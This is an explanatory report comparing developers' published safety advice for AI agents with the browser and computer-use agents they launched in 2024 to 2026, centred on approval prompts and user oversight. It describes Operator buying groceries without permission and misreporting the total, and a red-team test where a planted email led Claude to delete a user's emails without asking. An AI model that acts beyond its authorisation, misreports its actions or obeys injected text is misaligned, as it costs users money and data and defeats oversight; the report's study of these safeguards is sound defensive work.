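# Developers' published agent safety practices compared with the agent products they launched, 2024 to 2025

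## What did the developers advise, and what did they launch?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions with limited direct supervision. If a user asks a chatbot for help with the week's groceries, it returns a shopping list. An agent given the same request opens a supermarket's website, searches for each item, replaces the brand that is out of stock, fills the basket, picks a delivery slot and, unless something stops it, pays. It takes perhaps sixty actions in response to one sentence from the user.

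Many agents run such errands through computer use, operating ordinary software from screenshots. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the skill in *Developing a computer use model* as moving a cursor, clicking on the relevant places and entering text through a virtual keyboard. On the day Anthropic released its computer use capability, the programmer Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* that the customer's program sends the model text and screenshots of a computer that the customer provides. The model answers with an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. The program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or requires the person's input again.

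The method works without the supermarket's cooperation because the agent uses the same buttons as a human shopper. This also means that an agent in a logged-in browser can buy, send and delete much of what its user can. The text on every page it visits, including text written by strangers, becomes part of the model's input.

OpenAI, Google (including Google DeepMind), Anthropic and Microsoft published advice on building and running AI agents between December 2023 and August 2025. Starting in October 2024, they also released agents that click, type, buy things and send messages on a user's behalf. A fair comparison depends on what each document recommends, how firmly, and whether it had been published when the product launched.

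### OpenAI's white paper

OpenAI published the earliest of the documents, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, in December 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic when its goals and surroundings are more complex, it adapts better to the unexpected, and it needs less human help. The team judged that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, and they wrote mainly for systems they saw "on the horizon".

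Their advice divides responsibility among three parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the product that uses the model, which includes writing its standing instructions, connecting it to tools and designing its interface. The user starts the agent and gives it a task. If a supermarket builds a shopping agent on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the model developer, the supermarket is the system deployer and the shopper is the user. The roles can overlap. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI trains the model and runs part of the infrastructure, so it shares the deployer's role with the firm that wrote the app.

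The division matters because several parties could usually have prevented the same accident. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers, too late for a refund, that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model. The deployer could have stopped the agent from acting without explicit approval. The user could have refused to let a system known for mistakes make purchases, and even the airline could have required human consent. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They propose shared best practices as the standard for deciding which party fell short.

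They offer seven:

1. Suitability for the task: the deployer or the user tests whether the agent can do the intended job reliably under the conditions it will meet.
2. Limits and approval: the user authorises any action too important to get wrong, such as a large irreversible payment, and the developer, deployer or user blocks some other actions altogether.
3. Default behaviour: the developer gives the model common-sense preferences to fall back on, for instance that users would rather keep their money, and has it ask when the user's wishes are unclear.
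4. Legibility: the deployer shows the user the agent's reasoning and provides a ledger of its actions.
5. Automatic monitoring: a second AI system reads the agent's reasoning and actions and checks them against the user's goals.
6. Attributability: each running agent carries an identifier that leads back to an accountable person, and third parties could demand it before a payment or an exchange of private data.
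7. Interruptibility: the user can shut the agent down at any moment, the agent cannot obstruct the shutdown, and a fallback procedure deals with work left half finished.

The practices depend on one another. Testing comes first in the list, but Shavit and colleagues doubt that it can be relied on much by itself, because small error rates compound over a long task. If each of the sixty actions in the grocery order independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole order goes through without a mistake only about 55% of the time (0.99 to the power of 60). Until testing improves, they expect deployers and users to rely more heavily on human approval of high-stakes actions. But a user who must approve many steps gives each one less thought. The ledger is a less demanding substitute for approval when the user can easily reverse an action, and the monitoring system is for users who have no time to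 read the ledger.

Each of these safeguards also has drawbacks. A monitor built on the same model can double the computing bill or more, which tempts deployers in a competitive market to skimp on it. Identifiers and stored session data can be used for surveillance. Limits on what the agent may do make it less useful, and an agent that keeps asking questions becomes tiresome. The paper largely leaves the question of how to weigh these drawbacks against safety to later work.

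Shavit and colleagues call their seven practices an "initial" set and hope they will serve as building blocks for standards that society has yet to agree on. Much of the text uses "could" and "may". For example, lawmakers or others "could" require deployers to guarantee a shutdown, and a ledger "may" be particularly important. Some sentences are firmer, such as one saying that deployers or users "should thoroughly assess" whether an agent suits its task. But the paper attaches more than thirty open questions to the practices and never commits OpenAI's own products to following all seven, which limits what anyone can hold the company to.

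The paper also states that the practices "alone are insufficient" to fully address the risks of 2023's systems, let alone catastrophic risks from later ones. It acknowledges that none of the seven covers protecting agents from attackers who want to hijack them, and predicts that this will be a significant challenge requiring new practices. The most common form of hijacking is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file and the agent mistakes them for its user's.

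*Visibility into AI Agents*, an academic paper from January 2024, already cited Shavit and colleagues in its definition of agents, and its examples included booking a holiday and sending an email. Alongside the work of Shavit and colleagues, OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on agents and their safety, a programme it has since closed.

### The later documents

Google DeepMind's contribution of 19 April 2024 is much broader. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) examine assistants that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. The twenty chapters cover topics ranging from value alignment and manipulation to privacy, jobs and the environment. In a short companion piece, *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) argue that more autonomy brings more accidents from unclear or misread instructions,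 and they call for limits on the technology and much wider testing of its effects on people. Axios reported in *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges* (2024) that companies were building such tools but had generally not yet deployed them.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* is a guide for programmers, which Willison (2024) shared on 20 December. It mainly advises choosing the simplest design that works, which may mean not building an agent at all. For safety, it recommends extensive testing in a sandbox (an isolated computer or container that limits what the agent can reach) and "appropriate guardrails". It also notes that agents can pause for human feedback at checkpoints and that developers commonly set a maximum number of steps.

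Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (24 April 2025) presents a catalogue of agent failures compiled by the company's red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from older ones that agents make worse, and suggests mitigations for each category. Microsoft called the catalogue a first iteration.

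In May 2025, Google's security engineers set out three principles in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025): an agent must have well-defined human controllers, its powers must have limits, and people must be able to observe its actions and planning. Under the first principle, the system "should require explicit human confirmation" before critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data or authorising significant payments. They want ordinary, predictable software outside the model to enforce such rules. AI-based defences would be an additional layer, because they can fail in unforeseen ways.

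Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), published on 4 August, names five principles: human control, transparency, alignment with people's values and expectations, privacy, and security. The first is that people should keep control over how an agent pursues their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. In Anthropic's example, an agent that finds wasteful software subscriptions should probably get a manager's approval before cancelling them. The company described the framework as early and planned to revise it.

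Shavit and colleagues noted that the seven practices in OpenAI's 2023 paper did not include protection against hijacking. Google and Anthropic later addressed this gap, Google by making such protection the central concern of its paper and Anthropic by making it one of its five principles. The advice to require human approval before consequential actions is almost unchanged from OpenAI's paper to Google's and Anthropic's, which makes it the easiest recommendation to trace from one company to the next.

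The documents differ in how far they commit their publishers. Anthropic writes that it aims to adhere to its principles when it develops agents. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) describes an approach that Google is both advocating and implementing, although the abstract calls the framework "aspirational". Microsoft recommends its catalogue to engineers as a design aid. Some of the advice is very general. The security writer behind the Shostack + Friends Blog joked about the principle that an agent's powers must have limitations, thanking Google for the news. He then contrasted the principle with the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools. Even an obvious rule can serve as a standard if someone specifies what would count as meeting it.

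### The order of events

The table places the advice and the products on one line of time.

| Date | Company | Advice | Product at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Seven practices, by Shavit and colleagues | |
| 19 April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Ethics of AI assistants, by Gabriel and colleagues | |
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic | | Computer use, a public beta for software developers |
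| 11 December 2024 | Google | | Project Mariner, a research prototype that works in the Chrome browser |
| December 2024 | Anthropic | Engineering guide from Anthropic | |
| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI | | Operator, an agent with its own browser |
| Early April 2025 | Microsoft | | Copilot Actions, which carries out errands on websites for consumers |
| Mid-April 2025 | Microsoft | | Computer use for agents that businesses build in Copilot Studio |
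| 24 April 2025 | Microsoft | Taxonomy of failures from Microsoft | |
| May 2025 | Google | Three security principles, by Díaz and colleagues | |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | | ChatGPT agent, which joins browsing with research and other tools |
| 4 August 2025 | Anthropic | Five principles from Anthropic | |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | | Claude for Chrome, a browser extension |
| October 2025 | Google | | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model for software developers |
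| October 2025 | OpenAI | | ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent mode |

Developers launched several of the products under labels such as "research preview", which means an unfinished product released to a limited group of users. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) offered computer use as a public beta, and Platformer's *The AI agents have arrived* quoted the company's warning that the feature was "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Such a label warns users to expect mistakes, but any purchases the agent makes or messages it sends are still real.

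The developers later expanded their early agents. Google opened Project Mariner to American subscribers of its most expensive AI plan in May 2025. OpenAI built Operator's browser control into ChatGPT agent, retired Operator as a separate service within weeks, and then released its own browser, Atlas, with an agent mode. Anthropic kept computer use in its later models. It first tested the Claude for Chrome extension with about a thousand subscribers and had opened it to paying customers generally by the end of 2025. Microsoft also used the name Copilot Actions for an agent that works with the files on a Windows computer.

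The developers also updated their advice. In *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published on 4 June 2026, Microsoft's red team reports that computer-use agents have moved from research into production. It adds seven categories of failure, including one for attacks through what such an agent sees on the screen. The first edition had no dedicated coverage of computer use, although Microsoft had announced the capability for Copilot Studio days earlier. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic returned to its five principles and applied them to Claude Code, its programming agent, and Claude Cowork, which handles tasks across several applications.

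OpenAI's white paper and DeepMind's study of assistants are older than every product in the table. Only OpenAI's is mainly a list of practices for running an agent, with duties for the companies that build one. OpenAI launched Operator thirteen months after publishing it, and was the only company that had its own detailed list when it designed its first product of this kind. Anthropic released computer use two months before its engineering guide and more than nine months before its framework, so whatever safeguards the beta lacked, it cannot have departed from advice that Anthropic had not yet published. Project Mariner came after DeepMind's general call for limits but five months before Google's three security principles. Microsoft released both of its products shortly before its taxonomy.

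A product that stayed on sale can still fairly be judged by advice published after its launch, from the date of that advice onwards. However, Anthropic illustrates its framework of August 2025 with features that Claude Code already had, such as the rule that the agent may read files freely but must ask before it changes them. When a company writes its principles with a finished product in mind, some agreement between the two is to be expected, and it is weaker evidence of restraint than a safeguard that the company promised first and delivered afterwards.

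### Five possible findings

Comparing a practice with a product gives one of five results. A company followed the advice if its product does what the advice describes. It partly followed the advice if the product does so unreliably or only for certain actions, websites or users. It left the practice to the customer if it supplied the model along with instructions or tools, but the business building the agent had to put the safeguard in place. In OpenAI's terms, the model developer passed the duty to the system deployer. The first version of computer use is the clearest example, since the customer had to provide even the computer.

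A practice counts as absent here if neither the product nor its published documentation shows it, though a company may do more than it discloses. If the advice said only that someone "could" adopt a practice, its absence is not a broken promise.

Finally, a product exceeded the advice if it had a safeguard that the relevant document did not recommend. The result can depend on which document is used. A defence against prompt injection goes beyond OpenAI's seven practices of 2023, which did not cover hijacking, but would only count as following Google's principles of 2025. The main comparison is therefore between each product and what its own maker had published by the time it launched. Another company's advice did not bind the maker, though it can show what the industry already knew.

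## Do the agents ask before they buy, send or delete?

In OpenAI's 2023 white paper, Shavit and colleagues recommended that users approve any action too important to get wrong. They also want the deployer to give users enough context to understand what they are approving. A shopper can check a prompt that lists the item, the shop, the full price and the delivery address against the original request, but can't check one that reads only "Continue?" The paper leaves several questions open, including which actions should need approval, how the answer should change as models become more reliable, and whether some acts, such as forming a contract, should always need it. A company that ships an agent has to answer the first question, because it must decide whether the agent stops for approval before paying.

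### How Operator decides when to ask

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the product's risks, tests and safeguards. It separates tasks, meaning what the user wants, from actions, the steps the model takes to get there. OpenAI graded both by how much harm they could do to the user or others and how easily someone could undo the result.

When an agent buys shoes, for example, a bad search wastes a few seconds, but the wrong pair costs the user money or at least has to be returned. The policy therefore requires a safeguard at the purchase, as it does for sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI considered a few tasks, such as trading stocks, too risky even with a confirmation prompt, so the model should refuse them.

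In general, the model should ask before it finalises anything that would "affect the state of the world". It can fill a basket, draft an email or select messages on its own, but should stop before placing the order, sending the email or deleting the messages.

OpenAI gives two examples. In one, a user tells Operator to email someone and request a password reset. Operator writes the draft, restates the recipient and purpose, and asks whether to send it. In the other, a user tells Operator to delete every email under the label "GitHub Notifications". Operator selects the emails and asks whether to proceed, even though the user has just ordered the deletion. This second confirmation can still be useful, since Operator may have understood the order but selected the wrong emails. However, Operator does not say how many emails it will delete, so a user who wants to know must look at the agent's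 browser.

OpenAI trained the model to follow this rule, so the confirmation prompt depends on the model recognising from a screenshot that its next click will have consequences.

### How many mistakes, and how many prompts?

To find out how often the model went wrong without safeguards, OpenAI ran it on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI classed the other five as to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

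- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases in which the model wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food delivery order

With only 100 prompts, five serious errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 11%. These errors happened during ordinary errands, without anyone trying to trick the agent.

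OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, but does not say how it arrived at this figure. If the reduction applied evenly to the five serious errors, about one task in 200 would still end in a serious error. Confirmation prompts also prevent only the mistakes that users notice. A medication reminder with the wrong date looks much like one with the right date, and people who see many prompts tend to read them less carefully.

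A second test measured whether the model asked when it should. OpenAI used 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and found an average recall of 92%, meaning that the model failed to ask in about 8 of every 100 cases that called for a prompt. OpenAI judged that the model asked often enough to reduce the risk of harm significantly. The two results would be consistent if users caught nearly every mistake when prompted.

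An average over 20 categories can hide weak ones. Eighteen categories at 96% and two at 56% would also average 92%, but a user whose errands fell in those two would have an agent that asked only 56% of the times it should. Recall also doesn't count needless prompts. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% and be close to useless, and OpenAI does not report the number of unnecessary questions alongside its recall figures.

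By these results, OpenAI partly followed its own advice with Operator. The product had the safeguard that Shavit and colleagues described, covering purchases, messages and deletions, but it was unreliable, as OpenAI disclosed at launch.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

OpenAI said in its launch announcement, as quoted by Futurism, that Operator "should ask for approval" before finalising any significant action, such as submitting an order. Within about two weeks, Operator had bought something without asking. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, dates the purchase to 7 February 2025.

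In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services where he had saved his credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at Mercato, a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

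Operator bought eggs on Instacart for $13.19, plus $18.24 in tip and fees, including $3 for priority delivery, without asking for permission. It reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and had begun to tighten confirmation requirements and improve detection of ambiguous cases where the model should ask.

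One purchase cannot establish a rate, although OpenAI's "occasionally" and its 92% figure both suggest that this was not a freak event. Fowler had asked for a price, so Operator made two errors: it bought something he had not told it to buy, and it did so without asking him to confirm. A confirmation prompt is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, which works best if the model still asks when it has misunderstood the task. Here the same model chose to make the purchase and decided whether to ask first. A model that wrongly concludes that the user wants a purchase may also wrongly conclude that the user has already approved it.

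Shavit and colleagues suggested that agents assume by default that users would rather keep their money. They also advised choosing the least disruptive action that achieves the goal. The agent would have followed both suggestions if it had reported the lowest price and stopped.

Even if Operator had asked for approval, it might well have quoted the wrong total of $19.68, and Fowler could have unknowingly approved a bill of $31.43. Operator made a similar mistake when he had it look for a cheaper internet plan. It reported a plan at $13 a month because it missed the minus sign in front of the figure, which was the difference from his current price. When the agent writes the approval prompt, any mistake it makes in reading the page can carry over into the context that Shavit and colleagues asked for.

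### The later versions

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4o model behind Operator with one based on o3, a model trained for reasoning. OpenAI trained the new version further on data that included examples of when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. It scored 94% on the same confirmation test, against 92% for the old version, and asked before every financial transaction in the test. Developers who used the model through OpenAI's API stayed on the GPT-4o version.

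The perfect score on payments is encouraging after the egg purchase, but OpenAI does not state how many of the 607 test tasks involved a payment. If the tasks were spread evenly over the 20 categories, there would be about thirty in each. An agent that failed to ask one time in ten would still have about a 4% chance of asking before all thirty payments (0.9 to the power of 30). A perfect score on thirty tasks would therefore make a high miss rate unlikely, but it would not establish that the rate is close to zero.

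In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported a confirmation recall of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, which took over Operator's browser control. The card also gives lower figures for the two Operator models than OpenAI had previously published.

| Model | Recall in the model's own card | Recall in the ChatGPT agent card |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, GPT-4o version | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator, o3 version | 94% | 92.1% |
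| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

OpenAI does not explain the difference, which could come from a change in the tasks or the grading. ChatGPT agent's 91.0% and the 94% from May therefore don't establish that recall fell by three points. In the July card, the o3 version of Operator scores 1.1 points higher than ChatGPT agent. Even that gap may mean little, because OpenAI calls the 91.0% an underestimate and attributes a large fraction of the recorded failures to false negatives in the test, presumably cases in which the agent asked and the grader missed it.

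The July card also reports recall separately for critical actions. ChatGPT agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to permissions (such as who may open a document in cloud storage) and 99.9% of high-stakes communications. Staff manually tested the agent on eight tasks in which it might mistakenly share private data, and it passed all eight.

These results suggest that OpenAI got the model to ask most reliably where a mistake would do the most harm, which was the purpose of grading actions by severity. If so, the remaining misses fall mainly on less serious actions. As far as OpenAI's own tests can establish, ChatGPT agent followed the 2023 advice for payments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still has a separate section on user confirmations during computer use, next to one on avoiding the accidental destruction of data.

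### What 92% means over a long task

Even with a recall of 92%, an agent is more likely to miss at least one confirmation as the number of consequential actions in a task grows. If the agent asks with probability r each time it should, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it asks all n times is rⁿ. The chance of at least one unconfirmed action is therefore 1 − rⁿ.

If an agent asks before 92% of consequential actions, the chance that it fails to ask at least once is 57% over ten actions and 81% over twenty. The o3 version's 94% lowers those chances to 46% and 71%, a small improvement for someone who lets an agent send twenty emails. At the 99.9% that ChatGPT agent reached on high-stakes communications, the chance over twenty actions is 2%.

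The risk in real tasks may be higher or lower than this calculation suggests. Many errands involve only one or two consequential actions. A grocery order may take sixty clicks but include only one payment, so the relevant miss rate is close to 8%, or lower if payments are safer than average. Clearing an inbox or sending out invitations more typically involves ten or twenty consequential actions.

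Misses are also unlikely to be independent. If the model fails to recognise the send button in one email program, it may fail on every message there but ask as it should everywhere else. In the extreme case, if the model asked either at every step of a task or at none, the chance of an unconfirmed action would stay at 8% however long the task was. The harm would be more concentrated, though, because users in that 8% would get no prompt at all.

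An action taken without confirmation is not necessarily wrong. Most emails that an agent sends without asking will be ones the user wanted. Harm requires the agent both to make a mistake and to skip the confirmation prompt, which would be rare if the two were unrelated. Both happened in Fowler's egg purchase, which is a reason to doubt that they are unrelated.

OpenAI also chose the test tasks. Live websites change their checkout pages, offer one-click purchases and put fees in small print, any of which could make a consequential click harder to recognise than in the test. But Operator had safeguards besides confirmation prompts, such as pausing on email sites when the user stopped watching.

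### Model or fixed code?

All the figures so far concern prompts that depend on a trained model's judgement. Ordinary software can also trigger a prompt every time a fixed rule applies. Google's security engineers recommended this kind of enforcement in their May 2025 paper.

Google's Chrome browser now uses both methods. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the design for Gemini in Chrome, an agent inside the browser. Before the agent opens a sensitive site, such as a bank or a page with personal medical information, Chrome checks the site against a fixed list and asks the user. Chrome also asks before the agent signs in to a site with a password from Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords, so it cannot skip that question by misjudging the situation.

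For purchases, payments and messages, Parker's wording is weaker. The agent "will try to pause", then either get permission or ask the user to complete the next step. Parker compares this safeguard to Google's other safety classifiers, whose accuracy the company is still improving. The difference makes sense technically, because software can easily compare a web address with a list, but recognizing a payment requires interpreting the page. One shop labels the button "Place order" and another "Continue". Chrome therefore follows Google's advice about fixed enforcement for site visits and sign-ins, but only partly for purchases.

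Gemini in Chrome also has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each action that the main model proposes and vetoes those that do not serve the user's stated goal. It receives a description of the action but not the unfiltered content of the web page. In the egg case, such a critic would have had the information to detect the mismatch between a request to find cheap eggs and a proposal to order them. Parker does not report how often the critic catches such mismatches.

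Google's advice to users is equally cautious. Its help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, lists steps that users may have to perform themselves, including finalising a payment, accepting terms of service and creating an account. (Google kept its earlier prototype, Project Mariner, away from checkout altogether.) Users only have to approve other steps, including sending communications, changing their data, submitting web forms and scheduling events. The page warns that Gemini might still complete a purchase without permission. It also warns that Gemini might ask the user to take over a step that it can normally do itself, a needless interruption that recall figures don't count.

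Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* says that the browser extension, piloted in August 2025, asked users before high-risk actions like publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Users could opt into an experimental "autonomous mode", which kept certain safeguards for highly sensitive actions. As described, this matched the framework Anthropic had published earlier that month. The announcement doesn't include recall figures like OpenAI's, so outsiders could not tell how reliably the extension asked.

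One of Anthropic's tests exposed a weakness in letting a model decide when to ask for confirmation. Before the company added new defences, testers planted an email claiming that messages needed deleting for security reasons and that no additional confirmation was required. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Text that a model reads can stop it from asking, whereas a fixed rule requiring confirmation for deletions would have applied whatever the email said. Shavit and colleagues pointed out that fixed rules also have a gap, because an agent barred from taking an action could send a permitted email that persuades a person to take it.

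Since the pilot, Anthropic has reduced how often Claude asks for approval. The *Claude in Chrome release notes* record a change on 24 November 2025 that let users approve a plan once and leave Claude to work within it. In 2026, *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that Claude would automatically approve actions it determines to be safe, unless the user switches this off.

Users can now choose among three modes. In the first, Claude asks before each action. In the second, the default in the newer version of the side panel, an automatic check reviews every action and Claude asks only when needed. In the third, Claude acts without asking and without any check. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says the default mode's check runs before each action and either blocks a risky one or pauses it for approval. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*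 gives submitting a form as an example of a consequential action.

The default mode prompts the user when an action looks unsafe, for instance because it might leak data or follow a hidden instruction, whereas the pilot prompted them before certain kinds of action, such as purchases. A polite email to the wrong colleague, one of the five serious errors in OpenAI's test of Operator, may not look unsafe. Anthropic seems aware of this gap, as it advises users to watch closely, or consider the mode that prompts them every time, when the work involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.

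Some actions are restricted whichever mode the user chooses. In late August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibited purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions, and required explicit permission before Claude granted authorisations or entered potentially sensitive information. A later version allowed permanent deletions with permission. Claude had asked before making purchases during the pilot, but Anthropic prohibited them afterwards. The guide does not specify whether fixed code enforces these lists or the model is trained to follow them.

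| | Operator, January 2025 | Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Claude in Chrome, late 2026 | Gemini in Chrome, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Asks | Asks | Prohibited | May ask the user to take over |
| Sending | Asks | Asks before publishing | Depends on the mode | Aims to ask |
| Deleting | Asks | Not on the published list | Asks before permanent deletion | Aims to ask before changing data |
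| What triggers the prompt | The trained model | Not specified | The mode, an automatic check and a list of exceptions | A fixed list for sensitive sites, model-based checks for purchases and messages |

The table covers products for consumers. Businesses that build their own agents on these companies' models may have to arrange the prompts themselves.

Google and Anthropic both tell users that users are responsible for what the agent does. Google's help page includes mistakes and unexpected purchases, and Anthropic's safety page still lists purchases among the actions users are responsible for, even though its permissions guide prohibits them. Shavit and colleagues noted that human approval can serve to assign liability as well as to prevent errors. It is fair to hold users responsible for an order they saw and approved. The case for doing so is much weaker when the agent never asked, as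 when Fowler first learned of a purchase from his credit card app.

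## Do users read the approval prompts?

Confirmation prompts help only if users read them. Shavit and colleagues (2023) asked how to keep users from hastily "rubber stamping" harmful actions, and mentioned minimum review times as one possibility. A shopping agent might, for example, keep its "approve" button inactive for five seconds after showing the order.

None of the four companies appears to have built such a delay into an agent product. The paper raised the idea only as an open question, and it is unclear how well a delay would work. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes research in which well-framed delays helped people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that measures meant to force careful thought may teach experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. A five-second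 wait on each of 200 prompts a day would total about 17 minutes, and the user could spend that time looking at another window instead of reading the prompts.

Anthropic instead reduced the number of prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent. When it published *Beyond permission prompts* in October 2025, Claude Code by default asked before changing a file or running most commands, the typed instructions that can install software, delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic warned that constant clicking leads to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

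### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic thinks the higher figure suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

If most prompts are harmless, even a careful user will approve most of them. Suppose one prompt in 100 asks for something the user should refuse. A user who catches every bad request and also turns down 2% of the good ones approves 97% of all prompts. A user who catches no bad requests and turns down 3% of the good ones also approves 97%. Distinguishing the excellent supervisor from the useless one therefore requires knowing how many of the bad requests each refused, not just their approval rates.

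Other evidence points more directly to inattention. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Claude Code users do push back on some of what they see, rejecting 39% of the plans it presents for approval, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

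Even an attentive user may be unable to judge a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a few of which are also among the 80, the prompt contained too little information. For instance, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

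Anthropic also had a research vendor measure how often people catch dangerous commands. The vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

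The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a database were deleted, so a programmer protecting her employer's data might be more careful. Anthropic also published the result while promoting the feature that replaces the prompts. But the testers caught so few dangerous commands that real users could catch three times as many and still approve most of them.

### How well do people supervise other agents?

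People did better in an experiment with fewer prompts, all written in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The user's requests required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those requests.

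The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the required actions and 40% of the unrequested ones, taking about eight seconds per prompt. Their overall approval rate works out to about 73%, lower than Claude Code's 97% at least partly because more than a third of the assistant's actions were unrequested.

Some of those approvals may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Nobody had real money or messages at stake.

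Yan gave another 44 participants prompts for only ten actions. An AI model had selected the ten, which included all seven unrequested actions. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten did not make people noticeably better at refusing unrequested actions.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a working computer-use agent. Their interface shows the agent's plan, every action and regular screenshots, and asks before irreversible steps. Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, ran three tasks at once. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together got these results:

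- one of nine pizza orders was wrong
- five of ten recipe collections were wrong
- ten of twelve calculations of the savings from annual aquarium passes were wrong

In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket, although the browser showed only two. These figures combine the agent's mistakes with the supervisor's failure to correct them, so they don't measure how often supervisors caught errors. In a later study, also with twelve people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Among participants who missed an error, those using the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those using the old one.

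*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports similar overconfidence among 36 people working with a programming agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, having run only generic checks that could not reveal it.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to manipulate their visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. However, they followed the agent's path so closely that they noticed less of the rest of the page, and some people missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

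*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 participants in which confirming at intermediate steps cut task time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The placement of prompts may therefore matter as much as their number.

### Sandboxing

Anthropic first tried to reduce the number of prompts in October 2025 by adding a sandbox for Claude Code's commands. Sandboxed commands can read and change files in the project's folder but can't modify anything outside it, and they can connect only to approved internet servers. The operating system enforces these limits on the commands and any programs they start. Claude can run commands in the sandbox without asking, and the user gets a prompt only when a command tries to reach outside it.

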